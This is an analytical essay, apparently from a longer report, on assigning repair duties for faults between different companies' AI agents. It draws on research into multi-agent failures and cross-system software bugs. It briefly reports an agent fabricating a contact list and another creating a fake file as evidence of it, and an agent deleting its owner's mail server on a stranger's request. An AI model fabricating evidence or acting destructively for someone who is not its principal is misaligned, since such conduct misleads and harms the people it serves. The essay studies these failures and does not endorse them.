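# Assigning ownership and repair duties for interfaces between AI agents

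## Why a fault between two companies' agents may have no one to fix it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a browser or an ordering system, and uses the result to plan the next step. Companies use agents to answer customers, process insurance claims and negotiate purchases. When agents from different companies deal with each other, a failure can arise between them even though each agent does what its own company specified. The same failure will happen again unless someone changes something, but the company that bears the loss may not be able to make the change, and it may be nobody's job to make it.

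Suppose a buyer's purchasing agent orders chairs from a seller's sales agent on an online marketplace that a third company runs. The marketplace's order form has a field named "deadline". The buyer's agent enters 14 May, and its specification defines a deadline as the day the goods must arrive. The seller's agent accepts the order, but its specification defines a deadline as the day the goods leave the warehouse. The chairs leave on 14 May and arrive on the 18th, so the buyer loses four days of sales even though both agents met their own specifications.

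| Company | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Its own agent's instructions and logs, the order it sent, the day the chairs came | How its own agent uses "deadline" |
| Seller | Its own agent's instructions and logs, the order it received, the day the chairs left | How its own agent uses "deadline" |
| Marketplace operator | The order as it passed between the agents, and any complaints from traders | The order form, the definitions of its fields, the rules that traders accept |

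None of the three can see both agents' specifications. The buyer and the seller can each attempt a repair alone, but it may go wrong. Suppose the buyer works out what happened and has its agent enter the dispatch date as the deadline in future, so that for chairs needed on 14 May it writes 10 May. In the same week, after the complaint, the seller has its agent treat the deadline as the arrival date. The next chairs arrive on 10 May, four days early. If only the buyer makes the change, its orders from this seller arrive on time, but it now gets early deliveries from every seller on the marketplace that already took "deadline" to mean arrival.

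The chair example is invented, and practice in 2026 only partly resembles it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes agents from the company Pactum that already negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers, and largely for the freight carriers who haggle with agents from another company, HappyRobot. Reid and colleagues regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension of systems that already work. That seems reasonable, but it means that much of what follows is reasoning about a kind of trade that has barely begun.

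### What belongs to the interface

The interface between two separately owned agents is everything they rely on to work together: the messages, the meaning of the fields in them, timing, permissions and any shared resources. In the chair order, the interface included the order form, the two readings of "deadline", the four days in transit that neither agent mentioned, and each agent's authority to commit its company to a deal. The message format is the most visible part of the interface, and it worked correctly in this case.

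Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. Coupling is any dependence of one agent's behaviour on another's, including through a shared environment. Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, made up a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, so the file became part of the interface between them, although nobody had designed it for that purpose. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans kept telling them there was nothing to find.

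An interface fault can occur even when each agent meets its own specification, as both did in the late delivery. If the seller's agent had been defective, for example by aiming for arrival on 14 May but miscounting the days in transit, the seller could have found the mistake by checking the agent against its specification, and could have corrected it alone.

When an outage takes down the seller's agent, orders go unanswered, the buyer soon notices, and the repair is to restore what worked before. The deadline problem has no working state to restore, because the two agents never agreed on the field. Reid and colleagues advise companies to test their systems by deliberately injecting faults such as unavailable agents, delayed responses and malformed messages. A test with those three faults would miss the deadline problem, because the order's date is well-formed and a healthy agent answers at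 once.

The buyer's and the seller's specifications are each clear, but the two companies have not agreed on what the "deadline" is for, and that gap belongs equally to both. One could still call at least one specification bad, with some reason, because a competent company would ask what a deadline is for before trading on it. The marketplace's undefined field is a better candidate for the defect, provided the marketplace ever undertook to define its fields.

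Real specifications are also less clear than this one. Reid and colleagues describe a "specification-execution gap" between what a company meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while running. If the seller's instructions never mentioned deadlines and the language model settled on dispatch by itself, people could argue for a long time about whether the agent met its specification.

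### The same field with two meanings

The mismatch over "deadline" is a case of what Reid and colleagues call semantic divergence, in which two organisations' agents use the same words, field names, units or status flags but attach different meanings to them. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. They also illustrate the problem with a coffee order that a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share as a single record, with the delivery date 03-07-2026 and the quantity 18. The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July.

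The coffee order matters because it already uses the standard remedy for misunderstandings between agents. Agents can misread free text in many ways, so engineers replace it with structured forms that have fixed fields. A form can ensure that a field contains a date, but not that both companies mean the same day by it. Reid and colleagues concede that this weakness remains even when a marketplace requires everyone to use the same form. The failure also produces no error, because each agent proceeds on its own reading. Reid and colleagues add that the security group OWASP lists such divergence as something an attacker could exploit, so some misunderstandings may be deliberate.

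Semantic divergence produces the fault, and "cross-organisational opacity" makes it hard to find. Neither company can see how the other designed and configured its agent, or what state that agent is in while it runs. Each company's logs, identity records and monitoring also stay on its own side, and by default nobody can combine them.

The buyer's log shows an order for 14 May as sent and accepted, and the seller's log shows it as dispatched on time. Neither log shows a fault, and the problem appears only when the lorry arrives. Joining the logs would not help much, because both contain the same date. The agents interpreted that date differently, which the logs show only if the companies recorded interpretations as well as messages. Without that record, each company can insist in good faith that its agent acted correctly. Reid and colleagues expect this deadlock and want the parties' agreement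 to provide for it in advance.

### Cause, fault, payment and repair

A complaint about the chairs raises four questions that are easy to confuse: what caused the failure, who was at fault, who pays for the harm, and who changes the interface so that it does not happen again. The last two involve different obligations. Liability is an obligation to compensate for harm already done, while a repair duty is an obligation to change something to prevent the failure from recurring, whoever was at fault.

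An investigator with full access could determine that the failure occurred because the agents attached different meanings to one field. This is an interaction-level diagnosis, meaning that the failure arose from how the agents fitted together and not from a defect in one of them, so it doesn't identify anyone at fault. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why a search for the agent that caused a failure may not find one. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to pick out from complete records, or there may be no decisive step because several individually reasonable actions together caused the harm. Better record-keeping helps in the first two cases but not in the third, which they call "diffuse causation" and in which the outcome can be attributed only to the participating agents together. The late delivery looks like a small instance of diffuse causation.

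Fault is no easier. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks probing agents that had email accounts and could run commands on their own machines. One agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at the request of somebody who was not its owner. The paper lists five candidates for blame:

- the person who asked
- the agent
- the owner, who had set no access controls
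- the developers of the agent framework, who allowed unrestricted commands
- the provider of the language model

Shapira and colleagues leave the choice open and observe that psychology, philosophy and law would each make it differently. Their case involved one agent and one owner. The case of the chairs adds a second owner, possibly a second model provider, and a marketplace. Yet the framework's developers could restrict the commands now, before anyone settles who was to blame for the mail server.

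The repair can also fail to happen after the dispute is settled. Suppose an arbitrator rules that the seller should have asked what "deadline" meant, and the seller pays for the buyer's four lost days. The ruling settles fault and payment but leaves the field on the order form undefined. The seller may well decide that compensating an occasional buyer is less trouble than rewriting its agent. If the marketplace's terms instead make sellers pay for every late arrival regardless of fault, the buyer gets its money and nobody investigates the cause. Conversely, the marketplace could rename the field "arrival date" overnight, which would make it clear to traders but leave the buyer uncompensated for the late chairs.

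Technical work on these failures sometimes suggests where to repair them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) sorts them into 20 kinds and suggests, for each, the layer of the system where a change would most directly help. The layers include the model, the harness (the software that runs the agent's loop and turns the model's output into actions), the protocol that carries the messages, and the "mechanism", roughly the rules under which the parties deal. The kind closest to the late delivery is a record on which two parties disagree although the rules require them to agree, and the paper suggests changing the protocol. This is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't make the repair any company's duty. That requires somebody with both the authority to change the protocol and an obligation to do it.

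### Who can repair it, tier by tier

Whether anyone has the authority to fix the fault depends on what governance the two companies share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. If the buyer and the seller were the shops and the warehouse of one furniture group, a single manager could rule that "deadline" means arrival and have both agents changed. This would still be singular governance if the group rented its agents from a vendor, a company that supplies agents or parts of them. Shared ownership alone does not guarantee singular governance, because Reid and colleagues allow a division or even a team to count as an organisation. Two departments with separate lines of authority may therefore have to negotiate over the field as separate companies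 would.

Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, as in the marketplace. Its rules consist of an agreement on what traders commit to and an infrastructure of message forms, protocols and identity systems. The marketplace operator can repair the fault through the agreement, by defining "deadline", or through the infrastructure, by replacing that field with separate fields for dispatch and arrival. Some federations have no operator because the participants wrote the rules together. A repair then needs the consent of companies that have never had a late delivery, and the new definition may break some of their agents.

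Even an operator that can repair the field may have no duty to do so. Reid and colleagues aim to identify who is positioned to act on each risk, and they expressly make no policy recommendations. An operator might be able to redefine "deadline" in an afternoon but may not have promised its traders that it would.

Open environments have no common authority. The buyer's agent finds the seller's on the public internet, and the two share only the standards both companies happen to have adopted. Each company can still change its own agent, but the two changes may cancel out. A protocol steward, the organisation that maintains a communication standard, can publish a definition of "deadline" but cannot make anyone use it. The buyer may not know whom to contact, because many agents in this tier have no verifiable identity. It also cannot easily tell an honest misreading from a trick, which is why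 Reid and colleagues recommend that companies treat every unknown counterpart as untrusted. This limits the buyer's losses but leaves the meaning of the deadline field ambiguous.

A company can also end up in a harder tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that firms may class a system as their own to govern because they built it for human customers or suppliers, and that this classification becomes wrong once someone on the other side starts using an agent. If the seller had built its order desk for people, a human buyer might have phoned to ask whether the chairs would arrive by the 14th. The buyer's agent enters a date instead, without the seller having changed anything on its side.

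## Experiments on finding and repairing faults between agents

Someone has to diagnose a fault between two companies' agents before anyone can repair it, and what the diagnosis names affects who can act on it. Suppose three engineers with access to everything investigate why the chairs were late, and each gives an accurate but partial diagnosis. The first reports "the buyer's agent, step 12", the step at which the agent entered 14 May on the order form. The second reports "the handoff from the buyer's agent to the seller's agent", where a handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, data or authority to another. The third reports "the order form leaves this field undefined".

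The buyer can act on the report about step 12 because it owns the agent and can change the agent's instructions the same day, though some other sellers would then deliver early. The report about the handoff best describes where the trouble arose, but it is the hardest to use. It names two companies without specifying what either should change, and each can reasonably wait for the other. The marketplace operator can act on the report about the form because it maintains the form and can edit it. In an open environment, that report would have to go to a protocol steward, who cannot impose a correction. If the agents had communicated in free text, there would be no form to correct and nobody to send the report to.

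*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on where AI systems need human judgement, states a general requirement that checks at the boundaries between components bring feedback to someone who can act on it. Recent experiments on failures in multi-agent systems mostly produce a location for the failure, such as "agent A, step 12", and rest on the assumption that a developer can edit the whole system.

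### How many failures arise between agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected the data that much of the later work starts from. The data consists of 1,642 traces, which are step-by-step records of single runs, from seven software frameworks for building teams of agents. Their taxonomy, MAST, groups 14 kinds of failure under three headings: system design, "inter-agent misalignment" and the checking of finished work. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% of the failures.

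The true share of failures that are interface faults could be above or below 32.3%. That figure includes 13.2 percentage points for cases in which an agent's action does not match its own reasoning. This is a defect inside one agent, which its owner could find and correct alone, and excluding it lowers the share to 19.1%. However, some interface faults are probably counted under other headings. An undefined field on an order form, for example, might well count as a system design failure, because nobody wrote down what the agents needed to know.

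Misunderstandings could also be more common between two companies' agents than in MAST's sample. When one developer builds a team of agents, the same person writes all their instructions and has at least a chance of using words consistently. Two companies don't have that advantage. Cemri and colleagues had to leave out closed-source systems because they could not get traces from them, but those systems closely resemble what a company would deal with in a marketplace.

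Clearer instructions solve only part of the problem. *ToMAS* (2026) uses failures of this kind to build a test of how well agents track what other agents know. Drawing on earlier work, it reports that written roles and standard procedures reduce failures of system design, but misalignment between agents persists. Agents often exchange messages successfully and still fail to combine information spread among them. Defining "deadline" on the marketplace's order form would remove the cause of the late delivery, but a seller's agent could still receive the definition and ignore it.

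Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair some of the systems, including ChatDev, in which agents take the roles of a software company and write programs together. The original version completed 8 of 32 tasks (25.0%). It completed 11 (34.4%) with improved prompts and 13 (40.6%) with a new topology, which changed which agents pass work to which. Gains of three and five tasks could partly be luck, and the same kinds of change gave mixed results in AG2, another of the frameworks. These figures also count finished tasks, so it is unclear from them whether failures between agents in particular became rarer.

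The change that helped most in ChatDev was altering who passes work to whom, or who checks it on the way. If that ordering holds up, it is awkward for separate companies, because a buyer can reword its own agent's prompt whenever it likes but needs authority over everybody's agents to make this kind of change.

### Naming the agent and the step

Much of the work since MAST concerns failure attribution, the automated search for the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Researchers typically give a language model the trace and compare its answer with that of human experts. This requires a definition of the responsible step, and researchers use different ones. The differences matter little to a single developer but would matter a great deal to two companies in a dispute.

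*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest action whose correction would have reversed the failure. If no single correction would have done so, it chooses the one that would have reduced the failure most. In the chair order, two corrections would have worked. The buyer's agent could have written 10 May, or the seller's agent could have dispatched the chairs on 10 May. The rule selects the buyer's agent because it acted first. But it acted first only because a buyer has to place an order before a seller can fill it, which has nothing to do with who misunderstood whom or who could best prevent a repetition.

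Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, take the agents' roles into account when assigning responsibility. If one agent makes an error and a later agent has the explicit job of catching it, the later agent becomes responsible. This could make the seller responsible for the late delivery, provided the seller's agent had the job of querying unclear orders. In a team of agents with one developer, the developer assigns such jobs. But there may have been nobody to assign them between the buyer and the seller, in which case the definition doesn't help settle their dispute.

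Even experts who see the whole trace often disagree about which steps caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 289 logs from 121 configurations of agents. Three specialists, with between five and more than ten years' experience, independently marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked the remaining 56.1%. The paper attributes this to different ideas of what the agents should have done. Someone who expects the agents to search the web first will object to a step that looks fine to someone who would have started by writing code. A related difficulty is that several causes can interact, so the taxonomy in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels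 for one failure.

The 56.1% should be read with some caution because the specialists could mark as many steps as they liked. Some of their disagreement is probably about how small an error deserves a mark, and two people who mark different steps may still have the same agent in mind. Even so, if nobody had to repair a fault until everyone agreed on who caused it, the fault would often remain. The specialists also had no money at stake, whereas a buyer and a seller would.

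Specialists took about 31 minutes each to diagnose a failure from the longer logs, so three opinions on one failure took roughly an hour and a half of expert time. Paying for that time could cost more than the loss on a small order of chairs.

Language models can do some of this work. In and colleagues had each model analyse a log three times, ranked the steps by how often the model picked them, and scored the ranking against the specialists' votes, with 1 as a perfect score. On the longer logs, which averaged 33 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On the shorter logs, which averaged 8 steps, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. They argue that earlier benchmarks made models look nearly useless at attribution because they accepted only one answer per failure. They also found that different models disagreed with each other considerably more than one model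 disagreed with itself across repeated runs, and that combining models from different families gave better rankings. This gives developers a reason to use several models, but it also means that two companies using different models on the same log may well disagree about which step caused the failure.

In practice they would not have the same log. Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring how much a restricted view reduces diagnostic accuracy. They collected 220 failures from three agent systems, along with each system's inputs, outputs, instructions and design, then withheld some of this information from the model diagnosing the failures. The accuracies below are for their standard method, in which an agent searches the records itself.

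| What the diagnosing model could use | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| The record without the task, agents' configuration and system design | 57% | 23% |
| The record without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| The outputs alone | 54% | 17% |

Given only the outputs, the model still named the right agent more than half the time, but it found the right step in only about one case in six. To make a repair, an engineer most needs to know the exact step. Chen and colleagues also reviewed the 184 failures in Who&When, an earlier benchmark that records only outputs, and concluded that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them. They argued that output-only records may suit developers debugging agents on somebody else's platform but offer little guidance for fixing a system.

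No row exactly matches what the buyer knows about the late chairs. The buyer has the full record of its own agent but only the messages that the seller's agent chose to send. Chen and colleagues withheld the same kinds of information for every agent at once but kept the outputs of every step, many of which a trading partner would never pass on. The buyer therefore has more information about its own agent than the last row provides, and less about the seller's. Its accuracy could be higher or lower than 54% and 17%.

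Chen and colleagues also let the diagnosing agent test its guess by re-running the failed system from a suspect step. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step only modestly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. Re-running also requires a working copy of the entire system, so the buyer could not re-run its order without the seller's agent.

This research uses handoffs mainly as clues to where a fault occurred. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces a failed run backwards from its final result. It follows assignments from one agent to another, mentions of other agents, changes of speaker, and numbers or identifiers that recur in different steps. A language model then reads the collected steps and names one step and the agent that took it. Luo and colleagues tested the method with two models on Who&When and on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. In all four combinations,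 it located the step more accurately than the best competing method, by 1.84% to 3.26%, and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run.

CoLFA reduces cost substantially but improves accuracy only slightly. On LongRCA, the 95% confidence intervals for the accuracy gain start at 0.44% and 0.28%, just above zero. It is also unclear from this comparison how much of the gain comes from following handoffs, because CoLFA changes both which steps the model receives and how it receives their text.

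In the late delivery example, the value "14 May" appears in both the order and the dispatch record, so CoLFA would probably place those two steps side by side, which is where an investigator should look. But the model then has to judge each action against that agent's own task and the information it had at the time. Neither agent made a mistake by that standard, yet the method still has to return a single step and its author. The answer therefore leaves out the handoff, even though it was part of the evidence.

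### From locating a fault to repairing it

Localisation accuracy is the share of failures for which a method names the same step or agent as the experts. Repair rate is the share for which the system works after somebody changes it. Either can be high while the other is low, because an engineer may know which step went wrong but not what to change, or may fix a fault without understanding it, for instance by having the agent try again.

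The attribution studies measure how well methods locate faults, though some come close to repair. Specialists working for In and colleagues wrote down the ideal action for each step they marked, and a language model graded other models' suggestions against theirs, but nobody carried out the suggestions. Chen and colleagues use re-runs to help confirm a suspected fault, and their score depends on whether the suspicion was right. Wang and colleagues include repair in their definition of a decisive error, but in their method a language model writes the correction and then simulates what would have followed. They report a gain of up to 8.27% over earlier methods, which is also for finding the faulty step.

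Besides the trials with ChatDev and AG2, the direct evidence on repair comes from *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their tool, FlowFixer, works on Dify, Coze and n8n, platforms where people build workflows by connecting ready-made nodes. A node might call a language model, look something up or send data to an outside service.

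FlowFixer first uses a language model to write conditions for what each node should do, in a form that a program can check. Some conditions require a field to be present, some require steps to happen in a certain order, and others require results to fit the task, such as a travel plan that stays within the traveller's budget. FlowFixer checks the failed run against these conditions and scores each node. Nodes score higher if they violated more conditions or come earlier in the workflow, since an early error can spread. After selecting a node, FlowFixer picks a cause from a fixed list. The cause narrows down the possible edits, which are inserting, removing, replacing or appending nodes and swapping their order. FlowFixer discards edits that would break conditions elsewhere and runs the modified workflow to see whether it works.

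The tool repaired 71.3% of the failures, beating the methods Ma and colleagues compared it with by 11.9% to 27.6%. It was also better at finding the responsible node and the cause. Ma and colleagues removed parts of the tool one at a time and report that its list of causes and its knowledge of matching repairs both contributed to the result. This is fairly good evidence that a diagnosis can lead to a working repair when it is specific enough to suggest an edit and the person who receives it is free to make that edit.

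Some of these edits are in effect interface repairs. If a node returns its answer in a form that the next one cannot use, the prescribed remedy is to validate the format and align the interface. If the two chair agents were in one workflow, FlowFixer might detect that the goods had to arrive by 14 May and repair the fault by inserting a node to convert the arrival date into a dispatch date. It could do this because it can read the configuration on both sides of the handoff and add a node between them. If the two sides belonged to different companies, somebody would first have to decide who owned the converter and who would update it when the seller moved its warehouse.

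FlowFixer's list of causes mentions other owners only briefly, where it includes outside services that stop responding. The owner of a workflow cannot repair somebody else's service, so the tool makes the workflow more robust, for example by having it retry. That helps with an outage but not with a disagreement over what "deadline" means.

FlowFixer checks each edit before running it because, as Ma and colleagues recognize, an edit that looks right locally can violate assumptions elsewhere. The check covers the workflow under repair, but not early deliveries from the buyer's other sellers, so a repair rate for one workflow would count the buyer's change as a success.

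According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), failures in multi-agent systems rarely lead to structural improvement even once someone has identified them, because the systems mostly lack any means of turning a diagnosis into new roles or a new organisation. The survey is discussing the ability of systems to improve themselves, and a developer could still make the changes by hand. When the agents belong to different companies, this depends on finding a person with authority over both sides.

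### What changes with two owners

None of these experiments divides the logs or the editing rights between owners. Chen and colleagues sometimes restrict the view, but equally for all agents, and FlowFixer may edit any node in the workflow. The repair rates therefore apply to a party that can read and change everything, and the buyer and the seller have no such party.

If FlowFixer could edit only the buyer's half of a workflow, it would have fewer repairs to choose from and presumably succeed less often, and the size of that drop matters. Many interface faults may be fixable from one side. For example, a company that receives dates in an unfamiliar format can convert them on arrival. If most faults are like that, companies can mostly handle repairs themselves and only need to know that something is wrong. If most require a change to the shared form or to both agents at once, companies acting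 alone will not fix much, however accurate the diagnosis. A repair rate of 71.3% with unlimited editing rights is compatible with either possibility.

Two owners can also each repair the same fault, as in the case of the chairs that came four days early. FlowFixer searches for a repair to a workflow that doesn't otherwise change, so if each company used such a tool on its own agent, both changes could pass their own tests and still conflict with each other. The experiments don't measure how often this would happen, because only one party makes repairs in them.

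A diagnosis would also have to pass from one company to another. A developer whose own tool reports a fault at step 12 can check the trace. But if a buyer's tool reports a fault in the seller's agent, the seller cannot see the records behind the claim, and the method names the right agent about two times in three under good conditions. The seller would have some reason to do nothing. Logs that the companies could join would make the claim easier to check, but the seller might still prefer a definition of the responsible step that puts the fault on the buyer.

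Researchers could test much of this with existing material, because the failures that Chen and colleagues collected come with systems that can be run again. An experimenter could assign the agents in each system to two owners, hide each owner's instructions and inputs from the other, and let each edit only their own side. In further runs, both owners could make repairs without consulting each other, or an outsider could change only the format of the messages. Comparing these repair rates with the rate under full editing rights would give a first idea of how many faults need an interface owner, a named party with the duty and authority to specify, monitor and repair the interface. The experimenter would have to leave out the 44 failures from SWE-Agent, which is a single agent with several modules, and identify which of the other 176 arose between agents.

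## Who repairs failures between independently maintained software systems

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest field evidence comes from cloud software. Separate projects have connected their systems for years, and their public issue trackers record what broke and who changed what. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) used such records to study failures between systems. These systems are programs that store and process data, not AI agents, and they mostly respond to the same input in the same way. But different teams maintain them, and the failures have the same structure as the late delivery of the chairs.

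### Failures in which neither system is faulty

Tang and colleagues define a cross-system interaction failure as one that arises between two independent systems even though each works correctly by its own specification. One system requests a service from another, such as reading a file, but the two make different assumptions about the request or the reply. They cite the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost because of mismatched units, as a classic case. They count outages separately.

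A failure between Spark and HDFS shows how this happens. HDFS stores files, and Spark analyses the data in them. When Spark requests a file, HDFS also reports the file's size, but it reports -1 for compressed files. Spark required every size to be zero or more, so it rejected these files as invalid and the job failed. HDFS was following its own convention, and Spark's check was sensible because no file has a negative size. The two systems interpreted the same value differently, much as the seller's agent took 14 May to be the dispatch date and the buyer's agent took it to be the arrival date.

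Tang and colleagues looked for failures between systems in 55 public incident reports from Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services, and found 11 (20%). The median incident lasted 106 minutes, and eight of the 11 also disrupted other services. In one, a monitor that Google had deregistered reported zero resource usage for the user ID system. Google's quota system treated this as the expected load and cut the user ID system's capacity, which disrupted YouTube and Gmail.

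Only four of the 11 reports mention a code fix related to the interaction. The others mention no such fix, or only general measures such as stricter deployment procedures and more testing. This is weak evidence that the interactions went unrepaired, because public incident reports are short and a company may fix something without announcing it. Google owned both systems in its incident, so it could have repaired either one.

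The open-source records are more detailed. Tang and colleagues inspected a random sample of 360 from 1,428 serious, resolved issues involving seven widely used systems, including Spark and HDFS, and found that 120 were cross-system interaction failures.

### The requesting system usually makes the repair

Developers merged a code fix in 115 of the 120 cases. In all but one, they changed the system that had made the request. Tang and colleagues give two reasons. The requesting system's developers have more incentive to fix the problem, and changing the answering system could break other programs that rely on its current behaviour. In the one exception, the answering system had violated its published interface, which its developers regarded as a bug.

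Repair experiments with full editing rights do not show how many interface faults one side can fix alone. In this sample, one side could fix 115 out of 120 alone, at least well enough to close the issue. This is not a repair rate, because the sample includes only resolved issues and would miss faults that each project left to the other.

Many of the repairs were also shallow. Spark's developers fixed the problem with compressed files by changing the lowest acceptable size from 0 to -1. Spark now works, but HDFS still uses the size field to signal compression, and any other program that reads file sizes from HDFS can fail for the same reason. Of the 115 fixes, 46 (40%, although the paper's introduction gives 42%) were like this one in that they added or improved a check or error handling.

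The other 69 fixes changed how the systems interact, which usually takes more work, and even some of these only made the failure less likely. The developers of Flink, another data-processing system, needed three attempts to fix one such failure. Every half second, Flink asked a resource manager called YARN for containers, or units of computing capacity. When YARN took longer than that to reply, Flink repeated the outstanding requests and added new ones, until thousands of requests overloaded YARN. In May 2019 Flink's developers made the half-second interval adjustable. In early November they had Flink withdraw its requests sooner, and 12 days later they rewrote the startup procedure so it no longer had to wait for each container. All three changes were made in Flink, so one side can also make a fairly thorough repair alone.

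In 79 of the 115 cases, developers changed code that the requesting system uses for only one partner, and in 68 of those the code was in a separate module called a connector. Flink, for example, has connectors for Hive, Kafka and dozens of other systems. Connectors make up less than 5% of the code but received more than half of the fixes.

A connector for this one seller could convert the arrival date the buyer needs into a dispatch date, leaving orders to other sellers unchanged so that they don't deliver early. But as long as the order form doesn't define "deadline", every buyer has to learn how each seller interprets it and maintain the conversions. The buyer also can't read the seller's specification, whereas Flink's developers could read YARN's source code to find out what it did.

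### Testing two systems together

Developers could run both systems together to find some of these discrepancies before they cause failures, but they seldom do. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check that components work together, involve another system that Spark depends on. A year after the study, Xu and Sun (2024) wrote in *Cross-System Interaction Failures* that the techniques needed to deal with such failures were still often unavailable or under-developed.

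Tang and colleagues tried a simple version with Spark and Hive, which stores data in tables. They chose this pair because it accounted for 26 of the 120 failures, more than any other. Their tool wrote data through one interface and read it back through another, using valid and invalid values of every supported type. It checked whether valid data came back unchanged, whether the systems rejected or visibly corrected invalid data, and whether different combinations of interfaces gave the same result.

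The trial exposed 15 discrepancies, even though developers had already fixed many failures between these two systems. For example, a decimal number with too many digits caused an error through one of Spark's interfaces and became an empty value through another. Tang and colleagues reported 13 of the discrepancies, of which developers acknowledged nine and confirmed two as bugs. In other cases, developers answered that users could resolve the discrepancy by changing the settings. That leaves the repair to the integrator, the party that combines components from several vendors into one system. Spark's SQL component alone has more than 350 settings, so finding the right ones takes considerable work.

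Only two of the 13 reports were confirmed as bugs. The definition makes a low count likely, because if neither system violates its own specification, each project can truthfully reply that its software works as intended. Testing can therefore reveal a discrepancy without obliging anyone to fix it.

Joint testing led to more confirmed bugs when one program's job was to manage the other. *Who Watches the Watchers?*, by Gu, Tang and colleagues, studied programs that manage applications such as databases on Kubernetes, a platform for cloud software. These programs upgrade an application, change its settings and respond when part of it fails, and the application's developers do not always write them. Of 412 failures in 13 such programs, just over half arose in interactions with something outside the program, most often the managed application. A testing tool then found 86 new bugs in six programs.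 Developers had confirmed 53 of these bugs and fixed 28 by the time of the paper. The comparison with Spark and Hive is loose because the tools and systems differ. Still, if a program meant to manage a database mismanages it, the program clearly has a defect, so its developers can less easily blame something else.

Those developers had a clear job but lacked information they needed to do it. In one program that manages PostgreSQL databases, they had to make at least three patches to the procedure for promoting a backup machine. Each failure revealed a condition for safe promotion that they had not known about, and one failure lost data. An interface owner for the "deadline" field could also lack necessary information if the companies on either side did not disclose how their agents used the field.

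### Faults that wait for another project

Gu and colleagues also collected only issues that developers had closed and fixed. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) kept only bugs that developers had fixed in the framework's core. Such samples are good for explaining what causes faults, but they can't show how often a fault goes unfixed because each project expects another to act.

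*InEx-Bug* (2026) classified 377 issues from NPM, a large collection of JavaScript packages, and separated bugs that originated within a package from those that originated outside it. Maintainers gave both kinds similar attention. Internal bugs closed in a median of 8.9 days, and developers closed 56.7% of them with a code change. External bugs often needed coordination between projects, and developers reopened 11.8% of them, after about 157 days. A closed issue may therefore mean only that the symptom has temporarily gone away.

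*What About Our Bug?* (2025) cites an earlier study of high-severity bugs in Debian and Fedora, two Linux distributions that include software written by others. The original developers fixed 13.9% of the bugs and the distributions' own maintainers fixed 13.3%. These figures suggest that repair by the affected side is less dependable than it appears from the sample of resolved cloud failures, though some of the other 73% may have been duplicates or impossible to reproduce rather than neglected.

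The closest example of a failure that was diagnosed but not repaired comes from OpenStack, a family of cloud software projects. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) examined tests that fail intermittently across several of its projects and found that they wasted more time than those confined to one project. A 2019 bug report about one such problem is marked as containing all the information needed for a fix, but the problem remains and no developer is assigned to it. When a test fails because of a known problem like this, developers usually cite the bug number and run the test again. One report can't show how common such cases are.

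### Agent frameworks and tool servers

Disputes over where to make a repair also arise inside a single agent, where the fix could go in the language model or in the harness around it. For *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 255 bugs that appeared only when the model responded in a particular way and the harness handled the response badly. The bugs came from two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and from LangChain and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents on a model of the developer's choice.

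| What the project's developers did | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Merged a change to the harness | 62 |
| Attributed the bug to the model | 39 |
| Took part in the discussion without settling where to make the repair | 116 |
| Did not take part | 38 |

Users submitted changes to the harness for 114 of these bugs, but developers merged the changes for only 43. In one dispute, a user complained that Codex overwrote his edits and suggested that the harness check a file's version before changing it. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem had to be fixed in the model. OpenAI supplies both the harness and the default models, so a common owner doesn't guarantee agreement on where to make a repair. But a common owner can at least pass the problem to the people who train the model, which the developer of a separate framework may not be able to do.

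Common ownership of a model and its harness may prevent some faults. In 39 of the 83 bugs from LangChain and CrewAI, the model's reply did not follow the format that the harness expected, compared with 10 of the 172 from Codex and Gemini-CLI. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI and Google designed their harnesses and models to work together. The products and their users also differ in other ways, so ownership may not explain all of the difference. The sample also favours bugs that attracted discussion or a proposed fix, and probably omits reports that everyone ignored.

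The accepted repairs often resemble Spark's new check. For example, LangChain's developers changed a component that expected YES or NO so that it also accepted "Not relevant (NO)". This kind of repair lets one harness accept more outputs without changing what the model produces.

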